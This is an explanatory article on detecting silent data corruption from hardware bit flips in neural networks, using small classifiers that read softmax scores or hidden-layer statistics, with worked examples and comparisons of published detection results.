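# Detecting corrupted neural network outputs with a small classifier trained on internal signals

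## How hardware faults corrupt a model's output, and how a classifier can notice

Concurrent classifier error detection (CCED) is a method for catching wrong answers that a neural network gives because of a hardware fault. A small classifier (the detector) reads a few numbers (the check signals) from the protected network (the main model) while it runs, and flags any output that looks corrupted. *Concurrent Classifier Error Detection (CCED) in Large Scale Machine Learning Systems* (Reviriego, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and its name.

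An output counts as corrupted only if a hardware fault made it differ from what the same model would have produced on sound hardware. Models also make mistakes on sound hardware, such as labeling a cat as a dog, but the classifier is not meant to detect those.

### Faults, flips and floating-point numbers

A computer holds every number as a row of bits, and a bit flip turns a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Many flips come from soft errors, which change stored or computed data without damaging the hardware. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) attributes soft errors to high-energy particles and decaying silicon. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds swings in temperature and voltage, and notes that shrinking transistors and lower operating voltages make graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, more susceptible.

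A transient fault does not recur when the machine repeats the computation. If a chip fetches the main model's weights (the numbers set by training) from memory for every run, a bit that flips on the way corrupts only one answer, because the next run fetches clean weights. A persistent fault stays until somebody reloads the data or repairs the hardware. Manufacturing defects and wear cause many persistent faults, but a soft error can also have a persistent effect if it corrupts a stored value that every later run reads.

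*Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports a lasting corruption in a small image-recognition system placed under a proton beam. In one block of 100 pictures, the first 61 answers were correct and the next 39 were all "bird", although the pool of pictures contained no birds. The answers arrived at the normal pace, and the system log, a memory test and the power readings showed nothing unusual. The system kept answering "bird" until the scheduled reload of the chip. A wrong result with no error message or crash is called a silent data corruption.

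How much harm a flip does depends heavily on which bit it hits. The common 32-bit floating-point format spends one bit on the sign *s*, eight on an exponent *e* and 23 on a fraction *f*. For ordinary numbers the value is

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + f / 2^23).

The weight 0.5 has s = 0, e = 126 and f = 0. A single flip turns it into one of the following:

| Bit that flips | New value of the weight 0.5 |
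|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Second exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| Last exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Last fraction bit | about 0.50000006 |

Flipping the top exponent bit multiplies the weight by 2^128, while flipping the last fraction bit changes it by about 6 × 10^−8, which is less than the rounding error in the network's arithmetic.

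Experiments on real models show the same divide. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, trained small language models while flipping one chosen bit position at a time in the inputs to matrix multiplications. They used bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. Flips in the top three exponent positions produced invalid numbers, flips in the next two made the trained model measurably worse, and flips of the sign or fraction made no noticeable difference. *LM-Fix* (2025) reports that the flips its detector missed in language models were mostly in the least significant bits and did not meaningfully change how well the model predicted text.

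### Why most faults do nothing and a few do harm

Chai and colleagues divide the outcomes of a fault into three types. The model may mask the fault, so that the output stays the same. The fault may crash the program or set off a hardware alarm, or it may silently corrupt the output.

Masking is common because a neural network discards much of what it computes. Each internal value is a sum of many products, so a small error in one product barely changes the total. Many networks also set negative values to zero, which removes an error in any value that stays negative. A network that sorts inputs into classes produces one raw score per class, the logits, and rescales them to sum to one, which gives the softmax values. Its answer is the class with the largest value, so a fault can shift all of these scores without changing the answer. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*,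 measured errors below 0.001 on one defective GPU and warn that later operations readily absorb deviations of that size. Huang and colleagues found that the network's shape also matters, because layers that widen the internal representation damp an error and layers that narrow it amplify the error.

A model that masks most faults can still be unsafe. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model, with random flips in its stored weights at a bit error rate of 3 flips per 10,000 bits. Most trials stayed near the model's normal perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text. In 26 trials (5.2%), perplexity rose above 100, and in the worst it reached 6,442. The average perplexity over all 500 trials would describe neither group well.

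Some corruptions are easy to detect. The largest finite 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10^38, so multiplying the damaged weight of 1.7 × 10^38 by 2 overflows to infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity then gives NaN ("not a number"), which marks an undefined result. Nearly every operation on a NaN yields another NaN, so NaNs tend to spread to the output, where one line of code can detect them. Meta (2025), in an account of how it keeps its AI hardware reliable, describes NaNs spreading from one chip until a whole training cluster halts. Errors that stay within the normal numeric range can take weeks or months to become apparent.

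Only a small minority of corrupted values are as obvious as NaN or infinity. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent defects in the logic gates of a data-centre GPU and examined about 600 million corrupted values. NaN and infinity made up 1.01% of them, about half were zeros, and the remaining 48% were ordinary-looking wrong numbers. They explain that NaN and infinity are rare because both require every exponent bit to be 1, which is many flips away from a typical value, and because the circuits handling exponents are simpler and fail less. Fewer than 40% of the bit-flip corruptions involved just one bit. A single flipped exponent bit, though a good model of an upset in a stored weight, is therefore a poor model of a defective arithmetic unit.

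### How often it happens

The best recent measurement comes from large language model training at ByteDance. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, ran a checking system over 35 million GPU-hours and confirmed 18 incidents of silent data corruption on 13 faulty GPUs. At that rate of one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, a single GPU would have one about every two centuries on average, but a cluster of 10,000 would have one about every eight days. In *Gemini* (2023), the first report on its Gemini models, Google expected such events to affect training every week or two. Meta reports silent data corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with a historical rate of one per million for bit flips from soft errors.

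These counts include only the faults that someone caught, so the true rates are higher by an unknown amount. Only three of the 18 ByteDance incidents caused a visible failure such as a NaN. The hardware's own protection doesn't help much. Error-correcting memory adds spare bits that typically let it repair one flipped bit and detect two, but it does not cover errors that arise during arithmetic. Lei and colleagues also found one real single-bit flip in GPU memory that it failed to report. Zheng and colleagues compared 23 defective GPUs with healthy ones and found no difference in error counters, temperatures or clock speeds. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective devices.

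Lei and colleagues traced every incident they confirmed to a persistent defect, whereas Reviriego and colleagues designed CCED for transient soft errors. The two kinds of fault differ less than their names suggest, because a defective chip fails only some of the time. When Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on one faulty GPU, only one run went wrong. Repeating a failed computation on such a chip will usually give a correct result, much as it would after a soft error. Purely transient faults matter most where radiation is strong, as in satellites.

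### The expensive remedy

The straightforward way to catch a silent error is to run the main model twice on the same input and compare the answers. This requires no training or knowledge of the model, but it halves the speed and doubles the energy use, as Reviriego and colleagues point out. It does so for every input, although hardware errors affect almost none of them. Correcting the error by majority vote takes three runs. For a model that already fills its hardware, this means buying a second or third set of machines to guard against an error that may never occur on a given chip.

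Repetition also misses faults that persist and act the same way each time, because both runs give the same wrong answer and the comparison passes. While the chip in the proton beam was producing its 39 "bird" outputs, a second run on the same chip would most likely have produced "bird" again. Running the copy on a different chip avoids this problem and still takes twice the computation of a single run. Checksum tests, which verify a matrix product against separately computed sums, take less computation but check one operation at a time.

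### The idea of the detector

CCED replaces the second run with a guess about whether a second run is worth having. Reviriego and colleagues rest it on four observations.

The detector only needs to catch harmful faults, meaning those that change the main model's final answer. It can ignore the faults that the model masks, which are the majority. Ignoring a masked fault is safe if the fault is transient, since it vanishes by itself, but riskier if it persists, because a flipped weight that doesn't change this answer may change the next one.

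Harmful faults usually disturb internal values. When an accurate model classifies a picture on sound hardware, one softmax value tends to be large and the rest close to zero. A fault has to change the scores a lot to overturn that answer, and the result tends to be a messy pattern that the model seldom produces otherwise. But if two classes were already nearly tied, a slight disturbance can swap them and leave scores that look normal for a hard picture. A fault could also push the model into a confident wrong answer. Memon and colleagues recorded only the winning class, so it is unknown whether the 39 birds came with odd-looking scores.

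A classifier can learn to recognize the disturbance from examples, which are easy to make. The builder runs the main model on ordinary inputs and saves the check signals. The next step is fault injection, the deliberate corruption of a model or its hardware. The builder flips a random bit in a weight, runs the model again on the same inputs, and saves the new signals if the answer has changed. Comparing the two answers labels each example, so nobody has to annotate anything by hand or describe in advance what corruption looks like.

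The detector can also be far smaller than the main model, because it only has to separate two kinds of pattern in a short list of numbers, not interpret images or language. In tests with the image classifier CLIP and the language model BERT, it ran more than 1,000 times faster than the model it checked. Most of the added computation comes from alarms, because each one triggers a second run. A detector that raises an alarm on 5% of uncorrupted outputs adds about 5% to the total computation, while running the model twice on every input adds 100%.

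### Measuring a detector

A detector can miss a corrupted output or flag a sound one, and a single accuracy figure does not separate these two errors. The counts below come from *TrainSDC* (2026), which tested a detector of corruption during the training of Llama 3.2-1B, a language model. That detector uses fixed checks instead of a trained classifier, but the same measures apply.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
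|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 861 | 348 | 1,209 |
| Uncorrupted | 1 | 813 | 814 |

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of corrupted cases that the detector flags. In this test, it flagged 861 of 1,209, or 71%. The rate depends on which faults the tester injects. It was 43% when a fault corrupted 10 numbers at once and 86% when it corrupted 100,000.

The detector flagged 1 of 814 uncorrupted cases, a false alarm rate of 0.12%. Because this estimate is based on a single alarm, the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

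Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine. Here it is 861 of 862, or 99.9%, and this figure is close to meaningless for everyday use, because the testers corrupted more than half of the cases on purpose. If *D* is the detection rate, *F* the false alarm rate and *p* the fraction of outputs that faults really corrupt, then

precision = D·p / (D·p + F·(1 − p)).

If faults corrupt one step in 10,000, the same detector, with the same two rates, has a precision of about 5%, meaning that about 18 of every 19 alarms are false. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports a similar precision in practice. Google's engineers repeated about 0.25% of training steps on suspicion of silent corruption, and 6% of those repeats turned out to involve genuine hardware errors. The low precision was tolerable because each false alarm required repeating only one step.

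Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold the operator chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more corrupted outputs but also flags more uncorrupted ones. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold, from flagging nothing to flagging everything. Random guessing gives a diagonal line, while a good detector's curve reaches a high detection rate at a low false alarm rate. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted output scores higher than a randomly chosen uncorrupted one, so it ranges from 0.5 for chance to 1 for a perfect detector. The curve doesn't account for how common faults are, so a detector with an area of 0.99 can still raise mostly false alarms when faults are rare.

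## Building a detector step by step

Reviriego and colleagues released the CCED procedure in 2023 and published it in *IEEE Transactions on Reliability* in 2024. Anyone who can run a trained model and edit its stored weights can follow the procedure.

### The two main models

Reviriego and colleagues built detectors for CLIP and BERT. CLIP has two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a phrase, such as a class name. CLIP is trained so that the two lists are close when the phrase fits the picture. To classify a picture, CLIP picks the class whose phrase has the list closest to the picture's, so it needs no extra training for a new set of classes.

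They tested CLIP with two image encoders, the networks that process the picture. RN50 is a 50-layer convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture. ViT-L/14 (ViT below) is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and relates them to one another. CLIP has 102 million parameters with RN50 and 427 million with ViT. The pictures came from the standard datasets CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and mini-ImageNet (100 classes).

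BERT has 110 million parameters. It turns text into lists of numbers, and a small added network computes the output from them. In the first of two tasks, the added network scores a sentence for six emotions. In the second, it finds the answer to a question within a passage by giving each word a probability of being the answer's first word and another of being its last.

### Collecting clean and faulty examples

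The builder first runs the main model without faults on ordinary inputs and stores the softmax values. Each input yields ten values for CIFAR-10, 100 for the other two image datasets, six for emotion classification, and roughly 100 to 200 for question answering, depending on the passage. A random forest needs the same number of inputs every time, so the builder has to pad the lists for shorter passages.

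Reviriego and colleagues chose the softmax values because there are few of them and a fault cannot change the answer without changing them. They left signals from hidden layers for later work. Checking the answer alone would not be enough. *Concurrent Linguistic Error Detection (CLED)* (2024), a follow-up on models that write text, points out that some outputs have no structure to check. For example, the label "joy" looks the same whether or not a fault produced it, but the scores behind it may form an unusual pattern.

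These clean examples include the main model's ordinary mistakes. CLIP with RN50 gets 61% of CIFAR-100 pictures wrong on working hardware, and its scores for those pictures still count as uncorrupted. The detector therefore has to learn to distinguish faults from hard pictures.

To collect faulty examples, the builder flips a random bit in a random parameter, reruns the model on the same input and keeps the new softmax values only if the answer changes. The builder then restores the bit before the next trial. Because the builder compares the new answer with the model's own clean answer, a fault that turns a wrong answer into the right one still counts as harmful.

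Most faults do no harm, so most trials yield no faulty example. Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026), in *ESupNNet*, built a similar detector for image classifiers whose weights they converted to a 16-bit fixed-point format before each flip. For MobileNetV3, a small network, they made about 825,000 weight flips per class to collect 10,000 harmful ones, or roughly one in 80. For MNASNet, another small network, about one in 19 was harmful. At one in 80, collecting 10,000 faulty examples from CLIP with ViT would take 800,000 runs, or about 23 hours at 102 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 picture.

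In floating-point weights, flips in a single bit position may cause nearly all the harm. *Dependability Evaluation of Stable Diffusion with Soft Errors on the Model Parameters* (2024) examined the 16-bit weights in the transformer blocks of an image generator. All were smaller than 1 in magnitude, so their top exponent bit was always 0. Flipping it to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. Flips in the other positions had a negligible effect on the pictures, and earlier work had found the same in BERT.

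If that holds for a given main model, only about one random flip in 16 can do harm, and nearly every faulty example comes from the same kind of damage. A builder could save time by flipping only the top exponent bit, as the Stable Diffusion study did, but the detector would then get no examples of the rare harmful flips in other bits.

### Balancing the data

Real faults are so rare that a classifier trained on data in natural proportions could be almost perfectly accurate by never raising an alarm. Reviriego and colleagues therefore used equal numbers of clean and faulty examples, with 10,000 of each for every image dataset and 2,000 of each for both BERT tasks. They also tested on balanced data, so their results give little indication of how many alarms would be genuine in use.

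The procedure leaves out masked faults, so the detector never trains on the resulting outputs and might flag some of them. This hardly matters for transient faults, because an unnecessary alarm causes only one extra run and masked faults are rare.

Cano-Páez and colleagues instead took half of their training data from harmful faults, a quarter from clean runs and a quarter from masked faults, which they labeled as uncorrupted. This trains the detector to flag changed answers rather than any disturbance. They also took the same number of examples from every class, and drew 10% of the faulty ones from flips in biases, the numbers that a network adds to its sums of products. Biases made up only 1% to 5% of the parameters, but the team considered them more dangerous because an error in a bias affects everything its neuron computes.

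### How a random forest decides

Reviriego and colleagues used a random forest as the detector. A random forest consists of many decision trees, each of which is a series of yes-or-no tests. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the first test might be whether the softmax value for "ship" is above 0.85. The result determines the next test, perhaps on the value for "truck", and so on until the series ends at a leaf. The tree then classifies the output as corrupted or not, based on the training examples that ended at the same leaf.

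Training a tree means choosing the tests. At each point the algorithm tries many combinations of signal and cutoff, and keeps the one that best separates corrupted examples from clean ones. A common measure is Gini impurity. For a group in which a share *q* of the examples is corrupted, it is

impurity = 2q(1 − q).

Gini impurity is 0 if all the examples are of one kind and 0.5 if they are evenly mixed. Suppose a group holds 100 corrupted and 100 clean examples, and a test puts 90 corrupted and 20 clean ones on the left and the rest on the right. The left side has an impurity of 0.30 and the right side 0.20. The average, weighted by size, is 0.25, so the test has halved the original impurity of 0.5. The algorithm then repeats the search within each side.

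A single tree tends to fit its training data too closely, because its last tests depend on chance details of a few examples. A forest reduces this problem by averaging many different trees. The documentation of scikit-learn, the software library that Reviriego and colleagues used, describes two sources of variety. Each tree trains on its own random sample of the data, drawn with replacement, so some examples appear several times and about 37% not at all. The algorithm also chooses each test from a random subset of the signals. For classification, the recommended subset size is the square root of the total, which gives 3 of 10 signals for CIFAR-10 and 10 of 100 for CIFAR-100. The trees then make different mistakes, some of which cancel out in the average.

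The forest's score for an output is the average of the trees' probabilities. With the default settings, the trees grow until each leaf contains examples of only one kind, so each tree almost always gives a probability of 0 or 1. Recent versions of the library use 100 trees by default, so a score of 0.83 means that 83 trees classified the output as corrupted. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds 0.5, unless someone changes the threshold.

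Each test uses only one signal, so no single test can check whether the largest value is unusually low or the top two values are close, although both would be natural signs of corruption. The forest has to approximate such patterns with several tests on individual classes, and it needs more tests when there are 100 classes.

Reviriego and colleagues left every setting at its default and described their results as a lower bound, since tuning or enlarging the classifier could only help. Other simple classifiers they mention are logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the signals, and support vector machines, which find the boundary with the widest gap between the two kinds of example. The 2023 version gives figures only for the random forest, so it doesn't show whether a simpler classifier would have worked as well.

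### Setting the threshold

The last step is to choose an acceptable false alarm rate. Reviriego and colleagues considered rates of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. They trained the forest on part of the data and computed scores for the rest. For each rate, they set the threshold so that the permitted share of clean examples scored above it, then counted how many faulty examples did too.

With 2,000 clean test examples and a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%, the threshold goes just below the 200th-highest clean score. A forest of 100 trees produces scores in steps of about 0.01, so many examples tie and the actual rate may differ slightly from 10%.

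For CLIP with RN50 on CIFAR-10, the default threshold caught 94.9% of harmful faults and flagged 8.1% of clean outputs. Limiting false positives to 5% lowered the detection rate to 93.3%, and allowing up to 10% raised it to 95.4%.

Reviriego and colleagues set the threshold on the same examples that they used to measure detection, which inflates the measured performance. The effect should be small because they had thousands of examples and adjusted only one number. A builder with enough data can avoid it by setting the threshold on a separate third set.

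### How much the detectors caught

The table shows results for all eight combinations of main model and task. The accuracy column gives the share of inputs that the main model gets right when there is no fault.

| Main model | Task | Main model's accuracy | Detection at 5% false alarms | Detection at 10% | Detection at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT | CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
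| CLIP, ViT | CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 98.1% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| CLIP, ViT | mini-ImageNet | 84.4% | 94.2% | 95.3% | 96.1% |
| CLIP, RN50 | CIFAR-10 | 68.7% | 93.3% | 95.4% | 97.5% |
| CLIP, RN50 | CIFAR-100 | 39.0% | 70.3% | 78.4% | 85.0% |
| CLIP, RN50 | mini-ImageNet | 68.1% | 59.7% | 67.8% | 76.3% |
| BERT | Emotion classification | 92.1% | 96.9% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| BERT | Question answering | 70.4% | 98.7% | 99.3% | 99.8% |

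The paper's main result is a detection rate above 95% when 10% of runs are repeated. Six of the eight combinations reach this rate, but the other two fall far short. With RN50 on mini-ImageNet, the detector misses about a third of harmful faults, and it still misses almost a quarter when the permitted false alarm rate is doubled to 20%.

Where detection works well, a false alarm limit of 10% is higher than necessary. At the default threshold, the detectors for CLIP with ViT flagged 2.0% to 2.6% of clean outputs and caught between 92.4% and 98.4% of harmful faults. On CIFAR-100, for example, the detector caught 97.5% with a false alarm rate of 2.0%. Raising that rate to 10% would increase detection by 1.2 percentage points but waste five times as many runs.

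Running the detector adds less than 0.1% to the computation time in every case measured. Averaged over 1,000 samples, CLIP took between 43 and 251 milliseconds per picture, depending on the encoder and the dataset, while the detector's forest took about 0.01 milliseconds. BERT took 8.4 milliseconds per input for emotion classification and 10.8 for question answering, more than 1,200 times as long as its detector. If the forest processed its 1,000 samples in one batch, though, the average spreads the fixed time needed to call it across all of them. That fixed time could matter in a system that handles one input at a time.

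### Whether an accurate model is easier to protect

The detector did much better with ViT than with RN50 on all three image datasets. Reviriego and colleagues link this to the accuracy of the main model. An accurate model's fault-free scores are tidy, so the messy scores of a faulty run stand out. A weak model often spreads its scores over several classes even without a fault, which makes a faulty run look less unusual. In their examples, which fit this account, RN50's fault-free scores are tidier on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100, and ViT's scores on CIFAR-100 are tidier than RN50's.

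The account is plausible, but ordinary mistakes and faults cannot look very much alike to the forest. Suppose the main model gets a share *h* of its inputs wrong, and faulty outputs look exactly like those mistakes. A detector that flags a share *D* of the faulty outputs would then also flag a share *D* of the mistakes, which alone gives a false alarm rate of *h·D*. If the permitted rate is *F*, it follows that

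D ≤ F / h.

For RN50 on CIFAR-100, *h* is 0.61. If the forest detected only model uncertainty, its detection rate with *F* at 0.10 could not exceed 16%, but the measured rate was 78.4%. The ViT results are similar. ViT gets 26.7% of CIFAR-100 pictures wrong, but at the default threshold its detector flagged only 2.0% of clean outputs, and therefore at most about one in 13 of those mistakes. The forest evidently detects something more specific than model uncertainty.

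How the builder selects faulty examples may explain part of the gap. A weak model has more near-ties between classes, and a slight disturbance can reverse the order of two nearly tied classes, so its faulty set probably contains more mild cases that are hard to detect. Reviriego and colleagues did not measure how large the disturbances were, so their data do not show how much of the gap comes from this effect and how much from messy clean scores.

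Their experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy, because replacing RN50 with ViT changes the architecture and model size too. A flipped weight may leave a more recognizable trace in a transformer than in a convolutional network, regardless of their accuracy.

Comparing datasets for the same encoder makes the link between accuracy and detection rate look even weaker. RN50 is almost equally accurate on CIFAR-10 and mini-ImageNet, at 68.7% and 68.1%, but the detection rates are 95.4% and 67.8%. Mini-ImageNet has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, which could explain that difference but not the one between mini-ImageNet and CIFAR-100, which both have 100 classes. With both encoders, CLIP is more accurate on mini-ImageNet than on CIFAR-100, but detection is worse. BERT's two tasks have very different accuracies and the same detection rate of 99.3%, although accuracy in classifying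 emotions is hard to compare with accuracy in locating answers.

The results of Cano-Páez and colleagues don't follow accuracy either. Their detector was a small neural network that took the logits of five image classifiers as input. Two sort ImageNet pictures into 1,000 classes, and three sort CIFAR-10 pictures into 10.

| Main model | Classes | Main model's accuracy | Area under the ROC curve |
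|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-S | 1,000 | 84.2% | 0.993 |
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 80.9% | 0.983 |
| MNASNet | 10 | 91.7% | 0.982 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 10 | 95.1% | 0.981 |
| MobileNetV3 | 10 | 93.2% | 0.962 |

Detection was best for a model with 84.2% accuracy and worst for one with 93.2%. Among the three CIFAR-10 models, it was slightly better for the least accurate. Detection was also better with 1,000 classes than with 10, the reverse of what RN50's results might suggest. Cano-Páez and colleagues think that 1,000 scores may carry more information about how the classes relate to one another. In an example with handwritten digits, a fault made a small network classify a 5 as a 7. The score for "6", normally the lowest when the network classifies a digit as a 7, was among the highest, and the remaining scores still resembled those of a 5. A detector has many more such relations to check when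 there are 1,000 classes. But the detectors for the ImageNet models also had a different layout and more than four times as many training examples, so the number of classes may not be the cause.

Cano-Páez and colleagues used only inputs that the main model classifies correctly without a fault. This removes most of the messy fault-free scores that, according to Reviriego and colleagues, make a weak model hard to protect, so the study doesn't directly test that explanation. But the results do show that detection can vary considerably for other reasons, even among accurate models that classify the same images.

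The main model's accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how well a detector works on that model. One could test the link between accuracy and detection more cleanly by saving copies of a single network at several stages of training, then building a detector for each copy with the same pictures and fault injection procedure. Accuracy would then rise from copy to copy while the architecture, size and number of classes stayed fixed.

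## Choosing which signals to watch

The CCED detectors for CLIP and BERT read softmax values, and the detector that Cano-Páez and colleagues built reads logits. Both are scores that the main model computes last. A detector can also read hidden activations, the values each layer passes to the next.

### Final scores and hidden activations

The final scores, or logits, are few, and every harmful fault must change them unless it occurs after the model has computed them, for instance while the model is picking the largest one. Cano-Páez and colleagues considered adding internal neurons to their check signals but used only the logits, because these condense everything the network has computed and because a detector that reads only logits doesn't need access to the main model's internals.

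Condensing signals can also hide a fault. Suppose a network gives three classes the logits 12, 3 and 2 for a picture, so the first class has a softmax value of 0.9998. A fault then raises the second logit to 40,000, which gives the second class a softmax value of 1 and the others 0. The wrong answer now looks just like a confident answer to an easy picture. The fault would still be visible in the logits and in the hidden layer where it began.

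In principle, the last hidden layer holds at least as much information about an earlier fault as the final scores do, because the model computes the scores from that layer. A detector that reads hidden layers can still do worse than one that reads the scores. An early layer of ResNet-50 outputs about 800,000 values per picture, so the detector needs a summary of them, which may leave out the effects of the fault. A hidden layer also contains no information about a fault that occurs after it.

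*TrainSDC* illustrates how much a detector's coverage depends on where it checks. Its detector repeats part of the attention calculation, in which a transformer relates words to one another, and caught every corruption that testers put directly into that part. Most of the corruptions it missed were in attention values and layer outputs that the repeated calculation did not cover.

The first layer with abnormal hidden activations gives a clue to where the fault arose, and a system that watches these activations can stop a run before it produces an answer. Hidden activations also suit models without a fixed list of class scores. An object detector outputs a varying number of labeled boxes, and a regression network may output a single number, but a summary of either model's hidden layers can have the same length for every input.

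### Feature-map tracing

Each filter in a convolutional layer slides across the picture and produces a feature map, which is a grid of numbers. In 2018 Christoph Schorn and colleagues proposed adding up the numbers in each feature map and giving the sums from all layers to a small neural network that detects corrupted outputs. In tests with bit flips on two main models, the best recall was 99.03%, the best precision was 97.29%, and the detector added at most 2.67% to the computation.

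Gauerhof's *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* describes FACER, a later version that also checks for noisy pictures and unfamiliar kinds of object. Summing the values in each map makes the signal less sensitive to an object's position, because shifting or turning the picture mostly moves values around within the map. Summing also shortens the signal, but not by enough. For an image classifier with about 600,000 parameters, the signal still had 5,704 numbers, so the detector's first layer of 64 neurons needs 365,056 weights, more than half as many as the main model has.

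### Eleven numbers per layer

Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023), in *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, still summed each feature map but replaced the long list of sums with eleven numbers per layer. Their method sorts a layer's sums and takes the smallest, the largest and the nine values that divide the sorted list into tenths. The paper calls these eleven numbers quantiles.

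Before deployment, the builder runs the main model without faults on a random fifth of the training data. For every quantile in every layer, the builder records the lowest and highest value that occurs, *q*_min and *q*_max. In use, the detector turns each new quantile *q* into a feature between 0 and 1:

feature = (1 + tanh(x)) / 2, where

x = (q − q_max) / (|q_max| + ε) if q ≥ q_min, and

x = (q_min − q) / (|q_min| + ε) if q < q_min.

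The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and ε = 10^−8 prevents division by zero. A feature exceeds 0.5 exactly when its quantile is outside its fault-free bounds.

Suppose the largest sum in some layer ranged from 100 to 400 on fault-free pictures. If a new picture gives 440, then x = (440 − 400) / 400 = 0.1. Since tanh(0.1) is about 0.10, the feature is 1.10 / 2 = 0.55. Other values give the following features:

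| Largest sum in the layer | x | Feature |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | −0.375 | 0.32 |
| 440 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 0.9997 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.73 |

The feature measures how far a value lies outside its bounds relative to the size of the bound. An excess of 40 has a noticeable effect on the feature when the bound is 400 but almost none when it is 40,000. The feature barely changes beyond about five times the upper bound, so with a bound of 400, sums of 2,000 and 10^30 give the detector nearly the same input.

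A single decision tree then takes all the features as input. Geissler and colleagues chose a tree because a person can follow its tests and see which layer led to the alarm. The tree also classifies the problem as a memory fault, noise, blur or low contrast.

### Peak shifts and bulk shifts

The quantiles can separate hardware faults from bad pictures because the two disturb a layer differently. Each weight in a convolutional layer belongs to one filter, so a flipped weight first damages one feature map. If the flip makes that map's sum enormous, the largest sum in the layer jumps, but the other quantiles hardly move because only one value out of perhaps 256 has changed. Geissler and colleagues call this a peak shift. In the next layer, every filter normally takes the damaged map as input, so the disturbance spreads to the other quantiles.

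Noise changes the whole image a little. Many feature maps then shift slightly, starting in the first layer, and several quantiles move together. Geissler and colleagues call this a bulk shift and treat blur and low contrast the same way.

The size of the peak depends on the number format. Geissler and colleagues tested only 32-bit floating-point models, in which a flipped exponent bit can multiply a value by 2^128. Only about 1% to 3% of their random flips were harmful, so they added runs that restricted flips to the three highest exponent bits. Their results therefore apply mainly to faults that produce huge values.

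Many deployed models store their weights as 8-bit integers, which have no exponent, so flipping one bit changes a weight by at most 128 steps on a scale of 256. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, note that this format often removes most of the risk that exponent flips will cause catastrophic failures. The remaining harmful faults should cause smaller peaks, so more of them could stay within the fault-free bounds.

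Ma and Bloom use a different hidden signal for 8-bit regression networks. They train the main model so that 32 fixed wave patterns can reproduce about 95% of the normal signal in a layer. At run time, the system rebuilds each row of values from those patterns and flags the row only if the worst mismatch is both large and more than twice the average mismatch. This method can detect corruption that doesn't produce a huge value, but it requires retraining the main model, which CCED and the quantile method avoid.

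### How well the quantiles work

Geissler and colleagues tested five networks. Yolo, SSD and RetinaNet locate and label objects, and the team tested each on both everyday photographs (Coco) and street scenes (Kitti). ResNet-50 and AlexNet classify ImageNet pictures. Each memory fault was a single bit flip in a weight or a stored activation. For an object detector, a fault counted as harmful if it increased the number of missed or falsely reported objects in the picture.

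The table shows how well the trees detected a harmful disturbance of any type. "All features" means eleven quantiles from every convolutional layer.

| Main model and data | Features (layers) | Precision, all features | Recall, all features | Reduced features (layers) | Precision, reduced | Recall, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yolo, Coco | 825 (75) | 96.1% | 98.4% | 2 (2) | 93.4% | 96.7% |
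| Yolo, Kitti | 825 (75) | 97.4% | 99.2% | 3 (2) | 92.0% | 96.8% |
| SSD, Coco | 429 (39) | 96.6% | 98.3% | 3 (3) | 94.9% | 95.9% |
| SSD, Kitti | 429 (39) | 96.2% | 98.6% | 2 (2) | 92.1% | 98.2% |
| RetinaNet, Coco | 781 (71) | 96.9% | 98.0% | 2 (2) | 96.5% | 98.2% |
| RetinaNet, Kitti | 781 (71) | 97.5% | 98.7% | 2 (2) | 95.9% | 98.9% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 583 (53) | 97.6% | 99.4% | 3 (3) | 96.7% | 99.5% |
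| AlexNet, ImageNet | 55 (5) | 97.3% | 99.0% | 4 (3) | 95.0% | 98.8% |

These recall figures cover wrong answers caused by noisy, blurred or low-contrast pictures as well as those caused by hardware faults. Recall was lower for memory faults. For RetinaNet on Coco, it was 90.6% for memory faults and 98.0% overall. The 90.6% figure counts a memory fault as missed if the tree classified it as a bad picture, although that would still have raised an alarm.

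The lowest precision for a single type was 75.8%, for noise in ResNet-50, so about one in four of that tree's noise alarms was wrong. Noise seldom changes ResNet-50's answer, so there are few genuine cases to find, and even a small number of false alarms lowers the precision. This probably explains much of the result.

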